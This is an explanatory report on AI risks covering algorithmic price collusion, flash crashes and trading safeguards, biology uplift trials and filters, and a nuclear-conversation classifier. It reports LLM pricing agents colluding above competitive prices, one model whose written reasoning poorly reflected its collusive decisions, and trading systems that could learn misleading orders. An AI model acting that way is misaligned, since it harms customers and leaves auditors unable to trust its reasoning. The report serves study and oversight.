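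new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this round + δ × best Q in the new situation)

In this formula, α sets how quickly the algorithm learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profit. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, an old estimate of 5.00, a profit of 0.30 and a best next estimate of 5.20 give a new estimate of 5.04. The formula contains no instruction to cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% for ordinary competition to 100% for a perfect cartel. Profits averaged 85% with two competing algorithms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

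High profits might have meant only that the algorithms had failed to learn to undercut each other. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to lower its price for a single round. The other lowered its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The algorithm that cut its price first usually lost more than it gained. Human cartels deter price cuts the same way, but these algorithms could not communicate.

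Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, applied the idea to financial markets. In their model, a few speculators know more than other investors about what an asset is worth. A speculator who buys heavily pushes up the price and so reveals what it knows. The speculators earn most as a group if they all trade cautiously, but each is tempted to trade more. When Q-learning algorithms replaced the speculators, they learned to trade cautiously and earned more than competitive profits "without agreement, communication, or intent".

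They did so in two ways. Where there was little random trading, an unexpected price movement suggested that another speculator had traded aggressively, and the algorithms retaliated. Where there was more random trading, they came to trade cautiously without any retaliation. An aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, after which an algorithm might stop trying such trades and never learn that they were profitable on average. Since all the algorithms learned in the same way, they all made the same mistake. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would not detect this second kind of behavior.

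### Language models as sellers

Q-learning algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices. Half a million rounds would take about 1,400 years at one round a day, or less than six days at one a second. Language models don't need that many. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which pricing agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions moved prices up or down, so a shop owner might encourage collusion without realising it.

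In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied language models acting as sellers in a simulated auction where both buyers and sellers could make offers. According to the survey, sellers colluded much more when they could message one another. Pressure from an authority figure increased collusion, and oversight by a regulator reduced it.

To detect collusion by a company's AI agent, an auditor would have to examine the agent's prices as well as its written reasoning. The survey reports that *Faithful yet Collusive*, a comparison of models, found that the most collusive model stated its cooperative aim openly, but its written reasoning was a poor guide to how it reached its decisions. The model whose written reasoning most accurately reflected its decisions still charged more than the competitive price.

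### Evidence from real markets

The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. Calvano and colleagues' main market had two sellers, constant costs and no new competitors, and they found that collusion weakened as sellers were added. Language models also may not trade like people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that the models did not reliably produce the large price bubbles that people create in similar experiments. This limits what simulations can show about markets where people and AI trade together, but it also suggests that replacing some human traders with AI could make bubbles less common.

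The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which began adopting pricing software widely in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues found that profit margins in areas with two or three stations rose only where all the stations had adopted the software. Stations without local competitors gained nothing. If the software had merely been better at judging what drivers would pay, those stations should have gained too, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. But Assad and colleagues had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often stations adjusted their prices and in the size of the adjustments.

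There is less evidence from financial markets. The survey found that most studies of trading agents use simulations and few observe agents trading together in a live market. Companies that let learning software set their prices have had public warning since 2020 that the software may learn to avoid competing, though how often this happens is unknown.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 when a fund manager began selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the share market. The seller's software was set to sell at a target of 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the software sold faster.

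The futures fell by 5% in four and a half minutes, according to the timings in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price stabilised.

During the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before partly recovering to end the day down 348, MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported. Some individual shares moved even more sharply. Many automated traders had withdrawn, and some shares sold for a penny while others sold for $100,000. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from recent ones. A sale of a $40 share for $20 still stood, because that price was only 50% away.

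This kind of crash was foreseeable. In October 1987, programs designed to sell as prices fell contributed to the worst one-day drop in the Dow's history, and American exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts the following year. But trading was not halted across the market on 6 May 2010, because the market as a whole did not fall far enough to trigger a halt.

Explaining the crash took much longer than stopping it. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings at the end of September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Five years after the crash, American authorities alleged that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to it through manipulation, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing deceptive orders. Economists still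 disagree about how much each factor mattered. One recovery cannot prove that the five-second pause caused it, but the pause took effect before anyone knew about the fund manager or Sarao, so it did not depend on knowing why the market was crashing.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The cause of Knight Capital's loss is much clearer. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the American firm's order-routing software led it to send more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to the SEC (2013), this lasted 45 minutes and eventually cost Knight more than $460 million. The prices of more than 140 shares moved erratically, as Finextra reported, and a group of investors had to rescue the firm.

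The fault was in an old function that Knight no longer used but had left in its software. In 2005 the firm moved some code and broke the function without noticing. Seven years later, staff installed new code incorrectly and activated the broken function. This is the kind of accident Perrow described, but Knight had a warning before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, so its lack of a real alarm is more surprising than the failure to read them.

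A simple check could have stopped the orders. If Knight's system had shut down the router after it sent 100 orders for each customer order, the router could have sent at most 21,200 orders, or about 14 seconds' worth at the average rate. The loss would have been about $2.4 million if it had built up evenly. The person setting that limit would not have needed to know about the code from 2005.

The law already required such checks. The SEC's market access rule was adopted in 2010 and took effect in 2011, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The SEC found that Knight's staff had mostly listed their existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

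### How the safeguards have performed

| Safeguard in the United States | What it does | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halts, since 1988 | Since 2013, pause share trading if the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% in a day, and end trading for the day at 20% | Did not operate in the Flash Crash; paused trading four times in March 2020 |
| Limits on single shares, since 2010 | Pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast; price bands replaced the first version from 2013 | Produced 1,278 halts on 24 August 2015 |
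| Futures pause, in place before 2010 | Stops trading for a few seconds when orders would move the price too far | Operated in the Flash Crash, just before prices stabilised |
| Pre-trade limits, compulsory since 2011 | Make brokers block erroneous or excessive orders before these reach the market | Knight's were inadequate in 2012 |

Safeguards such as trading halts have sometimes made matters worse. On 24 August 2015, halts in many individual shares left traders unsure what the funds holding those shares were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors hurried to sell before the market closed, which pushed prices down faster. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the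 government suspended the rule.

Halts also don't prevent collusion. A cartel that adds 3% to prices in a market worth £10 billion a year costs its customers £300 million a year without causing a sudden price movement that would trigger a halt. Investigators have to look for suspicious patterns, which they can do even without evidence of an agreement. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, an American exchange, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Soon after newspapers covered the finding, dealers in several of the largest shares narrowed the gap.

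### Manipulation without intent

Laws against manipulation often depend on what a trader intended. US futures law, for example, prohibits placing an order while intending to cancel it before anyone accepts it. Honest traders constantly cancel orders because prices have moved, so only the intention distinguishes the offence from ordinary business. US cartel law similarly requires an agreement.

Suppose a bank rewards a trading system only for profit, and the system learns a pattern of orders that misleads other traders, though neither the bank's managers nor its programmers told it to do this. Prosecutors usually prove intent from messages, testimony or instructions in the code, and here they might find no such evidence. If the system is a language model, its written reasoning may not help either, since it doesn't always reflect how the model made its decision.

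Commentators disagree about whether such conduct is wrong. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* describes Dou and colleagues' result as a form of market manipulation, although the AI does not intend to collude. In a reply titled *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) asks, "How can you have wrongdoing without intent?" This is a reasonable objection to punishing someone, but customers pay the same inflated price whether or not anyone planned it, so a regulator may still have good reason to stop the conduct.

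Some laws already let regulators impose civil penalties without proving intent. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, for example, covers orders that give, or are likely to give, misleading signals. The SEC had to show only that Knight lacked adequate controls, not that anyone there meant harm. Such rules suit learned behaviour better, because a firm can test and limit a system even if it cannot fully predict what the system will do. But a rule based only on effects could also penalise honest traders whose orders happen to mislead others, so regulators would have to allow legitimate explanations.

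Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading systems went wrong. He also feared that these systems might learn to profit by making an external shock worse (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). A system rewarded only for profit could do this without being told to.

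### What regulators thought in 2026

In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by Les Commons. The Bank sounded more worried in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, which said that recent incidents had "further illustrated the challenges" of controlling both individual agents and groups of them.

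*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank still considers agents' use in the most important financial functions to be limited. In a survey of financial firms published that October, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures count firms across all of finance, so they do not show how much trading is done by agents. Traders interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for some time, though their interest in keeping them may bias that expectation.

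Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, is less confident that change will be slow. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this "could change quickly". She worries that agents may respond to the same event in the same way, amplifying price movements.

Suppose each of 100 funds has a 5% chance of selling £100 million of shares on a given day. If they decide independently, about five will sell on an average day, and more than ten will sell on only about 1% of days. If they all rely on the same model and it reacts to the same news, all 100 will sell on 5% of days and none will sell on the rest. The average amount sold is the same, but on one day in 20 the funds will sell £10 billion of shares. A regulator who examined the funds one at a time would find nothing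 unusual.

Breeden wants regulators to find out whether the financial system can observe and contain such behaviour, and suggests market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. To study the danger, the Bank and Germany's Bundesbank are working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, on its *Project Logos* (2026). The project simulates a market in which language models act as portfolio managers. Its results will have the same weakness as those of other simulations, but regulators can use it to test safeguards without risking anyone's savings.

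The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has concentrated on what individual firms should do. The consultation version of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contains 12 recommendations, including ones on testing, human oversight and dependence on outside suppliers. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the FSB published the final version in October. The recommendations are voluntary, and the industry group GFMA (2026) had urged the FSB not to make them prescriptive. These measures would have helped a firm like Knight, but they offer less protection against a crash in which every firm's system works as intended. The International Monetary Fund addressed that danger more directly in October 2024, when it advised regulators and exchanges to review trading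 halts and the collateral that traders must provide.

Regulators' most urgent worry in 2026 was cyberattacks, rather than trading agents. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, called the cyber risk from advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He asked firms to prepare for disruption at many institutions at once. A trading halt would limit panic selling during such an attack, but it would not restore a bank's payment system.

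### What would show containment failing

Nobody can predict when the next market crash will happen, but exchanges have circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move sharply, without needing a forecast. These safeguards have been tested mostly on simpler programs and on traders who calm down or reconsider during a pause. An AI agent might resume selling as soon as trading restarts, or learn to sell just before a halt, as investors in China did.

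The record from 2010 would no longer be reassuring if AI-driven falls repeatedly continued after trading halts, even though nothing had happened to justify lower prices. It would also be a bad sign if losses spread to banks and the clearing houses that guarantee trades before anyone could intervene. Success in stopping falls on stock exchanges would not prove much if agents did most of their trading elsewhere, such as in cryptocurrency markets, which run day and night on many exchanges with no common halt.

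Pre-trade limits would fail if every firm stayed within its own limit but their combined orders overwhelmed the market. Regulators could look for this risk before a crash by combining firms' trading records and checking whether their agents increasingly sell at the same time.

There is much less of a record to rely on for collusion. In 1994, Christie and Schultz published the pattern they had found on Nasdaq, using trading data from 1991. If researchers discover that trading agents have kept prices artificially high for years without any regulator noticing, containment will already have failed, even if no market has crashed.

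## Misuse of AI in biology

Prevention matters more in biology than in markets because no government can halt an epidemic in seconds, the way a stock exchange can halt trading. The kind of harm is known in advance, since scientists and AI companies have warned for years that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. They disagree about how likely this is, how much AI adds to what people can already learn elsewhere, and whether the safeguards work.

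### How uplift studies work

A chatbot's correct answer to a dangerous question proves little by itself, because a search engine may lead to the same answer. To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group, so they randomly assign people to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI, then compare the results.

The results of studies on AI misuse in biology depend on who takes part and what the participants do. Novices are easier to recruit than experts, but trained biologists may get more out of AI because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Asking participants for written plans is cheap and safe, but graders have to guess whether the plans would work. Laboratory trials measure what people can do, but they take months to organise and can only use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials.

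Small samples are a particular problem when few people succeed. Suppose 5% of novices complete a difficult task without AI and 10% with it. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A trial with 50 in each group would probably find no significant difference, even though AI had doubled the success rate.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) add in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that a good test needs a sound explanation of how AI would increase the danger. For example, a study of lone novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help a well-funded state laboratory.

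### The first studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study from early 2024 by the American research institute RAND, helped shape the debate. RAND had 15 small teams play the part of attackers and write plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts rated how workable the plans were, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time (p = 0.64).

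OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Some participants had a research version of the model with weaker refusals. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the written answers of biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those of biologists without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, but later studies have mostly left out experts, the group with the larger gain.

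### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, on harmless tasks that stood in for skills needed to make a virus. Of these participants, 77 were chosen at random to have access to the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

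Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times the other group's rate, so the result is compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a substantial help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

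People with AI did tend to get further. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them finished the easiest core task, compared with 55% of the others. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

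One explanation for the disappointing results is that a chatbot cannot teach people to work with their hands. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice also contributed. With colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, they studied the participants' chats and notebooks for one core task. The task began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer.

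The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. According to the notebooks, only 29 made their last attempt with a choice and a method that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, instead of 21% on the original count. People who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work, so correct advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

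### Later trials and newer models

The trial tested models that companies have since replaced several times. For most of its eight weeks, the best models available to participants were OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was released about two weeks before the end. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), counted four leading models released during the trial, and proposed running such trials about twice a year to check whether cheaper tests are still a good guide. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

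Amazon tested one of its unreleased models in a larger study of written plans, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Of the 139 people assigned to biology, some used AI from the start, some never used it, and some wrote a plan without AI and revised it with AI the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

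Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. The model met their standard only for radiological plans, and Amazon added safeguards until it no longer did. But the standard was demanding, because AI had to improve a score significantly, by at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans. A model that greatly helped people write a plan but not revise one would not have met it. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are only expert opinions about what would have happened.

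Trained biologists may benefit more. Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a test with 33 people with doctorates in biology. With AI, they scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the plans was fully workable. The test also covered only written plans, not laboratory work, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

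Anthropic's later reports are more worrying. In June 2026, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 concluded that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

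Outside reviewers writing for MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more trials with people, develop new tests with third parties and commission independent assessments. As far as they knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for expert-level help since May, so it was making its least certain judgement with tests that predated the model.

### Forecasts of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If these annual risks stayed constant, they would add up to about 3% and 14% over ten years.

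Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, and they considered this ability a sign of much greater danger. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey of 77 people about a similar epidemic in 2028. Their median estimate was still 0.3%, even though o3 had already matched the virologists. The surveys are not strictly comparable, because most of the later respondents were new and their question also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. But if the test result really meant a fivefold increase in risk, the later estimate should have been higher. Either many of these forecasters did not know about o3's result, or people give more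 weight to a test result while it is hypothetical.

The 77 forecasters also predicted the outcome of the Active Site trial before learning it.

| | Success with the internet alone | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a virology test, but they overestimated how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is at first, though there were only 17 of them. After learning the result, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

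Experts in the 2025 study also estimated how much safeguards would help if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a particular virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk in that case was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% with two policies: requiring companies to keep the best models' weights private and protect the models against misuse, and legally requiring suppliers of made-to-order DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these policies together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Nobody has tested that estimate, and it does not apply where the best models' weights are public.

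### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 when it released the model in May 2025. The company had committed to adding them if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters that check conversations as they happen and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies took similar precautions that year for the same reason.

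This meant that protections applied unless the model was shown to be safe. If they had instead required proof of danger, a small or inconclusive trial would have been a reason to do nothing. The Active Site trial began a month later and included Opus 4 without its filters. The trial's main result may suggest that Anthropic was too cautious, but it could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase in success, and Anthropic had no such trial in May. Filters also take months to develop, so a company that waits for a worrying result may not have them ready in time.

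The precaution also blocks legitimate requests, many of them from biologists. Suppose ten out of a million biology requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It will stop about ten malicious requests and 10,000 legitimate ones. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026, while still blocking fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic explained that harmful and legitimate requests can look alike, and that some medicines came from research on poisons. The reduction is an improvement only if the filter still catches malicious requests, which the number of blocked requests doesn't measure.

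### Filters, vetted access and DNA orders

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters in case the model complies. They can also limit who gets a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Vetting reduces the harm filters do to research, but it depends on the company recognising a dishonest applicant or a dangerous employee at a trustworthy organisation.

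Filters and refusals have to work on systems that nobody fully understands. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) points out how hard it is to set up guardrails without knowing how some AI systems will act. Screening DNA orders avoids this difficulty. Companies that make DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any.

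Screening works only if suppliers do it well. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported sending 38 suppliers test orders that good screening should have stopped, and 36 of the suppliers filled them. The orders did not come from terrorists, so thorough customer checks might have found little to object to. Even so, the test suggests that this safeguard was then far weaker than the one the Forecasting Research Institute's experts had in mind. Screening is also less effective against someone who does not need to order DNA, or against a new threat not on any list.

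### Models whose weights are public

Most of these protections depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Once the company publishes the weights, people can run the model privately, where nobody filters their requests or notices a suspicious pattern. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Nobody can recall published weights, so METR's proposal for two trials a year suits only models whose weights stay private.

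Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that public models are only months behind the best private ones. If so, people can already download models that are generally more capable than Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic thought needed the extra protections. General ability is an imperfect guide to ability in biology, especially if a developer has left dangerous material out of the training text. But filters on the leading private models can only be a temporary solution if equally capable public models follow without them. Meanwhile, the filters give governments and DNA suppliers time to prepare other defences.

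Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising safeguard for public models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of the text used to train some fairly small models. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject with little loss of general ability, and the missing knowledge was hard to restore even with lengthy further training. However, the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering also works only if every developer of a capable public model does it, because one developer that doesn't would make the others' caution ineffective.

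### Is practical skill the bottleneck?

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that people overestimate the importance of written knowledge. A weapons programme also needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work, and an organisation that can combine many stages of development. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo offers some support. In the 1990s the cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks failed. It did kill more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon, so a group that fails at one method may still succeed at another.

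In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. Learning to handle basic equipment takes days with a teacher or weeks without one, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. American universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology and related subjects each year, so the basic skills are common. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't require it.

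Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard creates a false sense of security. Their example is a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb. This shows that a determined person can succeed at difficult chemistry, but making a biological weapon is a different task, and we can't tell from one success how many others tried and failed.

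The Active Site trial provides some evidence for both sides. More than half of the novices without AI finished the easiest core task, which many people had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Yet hardly anyone finished all three core tasks, even though the organisers supplied a laboratory and materials. An attacker would also have to obtain these without attracting attention. The reanalysis suggests that the remaining barrier was partly bad advice, which better models could remove, and partly a lack of practical skill, which they can affect only indirectly.

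In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, examines how far tests of AI models are from an estimate of real-world risk. Tests can overstate or understate that risk. A high score on a virology test did not lead to success in the laboratory in 2025, but novices' failure over eight weeks does not show what a trained team could do in a year.

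### Results that should change minds

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how they would react to a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, the median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic would rise to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The forecasters expect much lower success rates of about 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

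A trial as large as the first would have about a 95% chance of detecting the gap between 5% and 25%. If it showed that AI now helps that much, people who consider practical skill the main barrier should change their minds. If AI made no difference in a trial with several hundred participants, current models and proper training in using them, people who fear that AI will help novices should worry less. They could still worry about experts until someone runs a laboratory trial with trained biologists, who may need less help to become dangerous.

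Safeguards also need a public record. Independent testers could report how long they take to defeat each company's filters and how many legitimate requests those filters block. Governments could regularly send test orders to DNA suppliers and publish the share that the suppliers stop. If the filters held for months at a time and suppliers stopped nearly all the test orders, that would be good reason to think the risk is manageable even with more capable models. If a public model gave novices substantial help in a laboratory trial, that would be strong evidence against this view, because only the checks on DNA and other materials would then keep those novices from making a weapon.

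## AI and nuclear weapons

Control over materials has always been the main barrier to making a nuclear weapon, even for people who know how to make one. People who cite nuclear weapons as an AI danger nobody can predict or control often conflate two claims. The first is that AI could help someone obtain a weapon. The second is that AI used in military advice or early warning could lead a nuclear-armed government to use its weapons.

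### Why knowledge is not enough

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is a particular form of uranium or plutonium. Producing it takes large, expensive industrial plants that are hard to hide from satellites and international inspectors. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, describes a modern weapon as probably beyond any non-state group. A non-state group might manage to build a crude device using public information, so experts generally regard access to fissile material as the main bottleneck. Governments keep most of this material behind armed guards and fortified barriers.

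These defences work whatever a thief has learned from a chatbot. It is also reassuring that fissile material, unlike a virus, does not multiply. But the defences are not perfect, and police have seized small amounts of weapons-usable uranium from smugglers since the 1990s. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research summary by the AI industry's safety body, concludes that AI might speed up existing threats more than create new ones. AI could help criminals overcome practical obstacles to acquiring material or sabotaging a plant. If so, a model's skill at planning or hacking may matter more than its knowledge of physics.

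Governments, unlike criminals, can build the plants needed to make nuclear weapons. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, long before anyone could use a language model for advice. AI might help a government hide a weapons programme, but it might also help inspectors find one.

### Detecting worrying conversations

AI companies can also look for users who seem to want a weapon. This is hard for a private company to do alone, because much of what makes an answer dangerous is secret. In April 2024 Anthropic therefore began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models for dangerous information in a secure setting, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs they were allowed to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts nuclear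 conversations into harmless and worrying ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's launch that August.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that, in tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, with an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The test used more than 300 prompts, all artificial to protect users' privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

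The test included few harmless prompts. The classifier missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts and made no other mistakes, and it was wrong on 3.8% of all prompts. Worrying prompts must therefore have made up about 73% of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, that leaves about 80 harmless ones. The classifier raised no false alarms on these, but by the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%.

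As with biology requests, nearly all conversations in real use are harmless. Suppose ten in every million are worrying and the classifier catches nine or ten of them.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | About 1 in 4,200 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About half |

To show that the rate is below 0.001%, Anthropic would need about 300,000 harmless test conversations without a mistake.

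A false alarm matters little if it only triggers a second automatic check, but it is more serious if it gets a physics student blocked or reported to the authorities. When Anthropic tried the classifier on a portion of its real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East. These proved harmless when flagged conversations were reviewed together in a further step. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The announcement gave no error rates for real traffic, and results on artificial prompts are weak evidence that it would detect a spy who disguises his questions. The classifier also cannot monitor what people ask a model they have downloaded.

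### Early warning and the meaning of an alarm

Guarding fissile material does not reduce the second danger, because the governments concerned already have nuclear weapons. American warning systems use partly automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that AI could change how these systems process, verify and present information as the United States modernises them.

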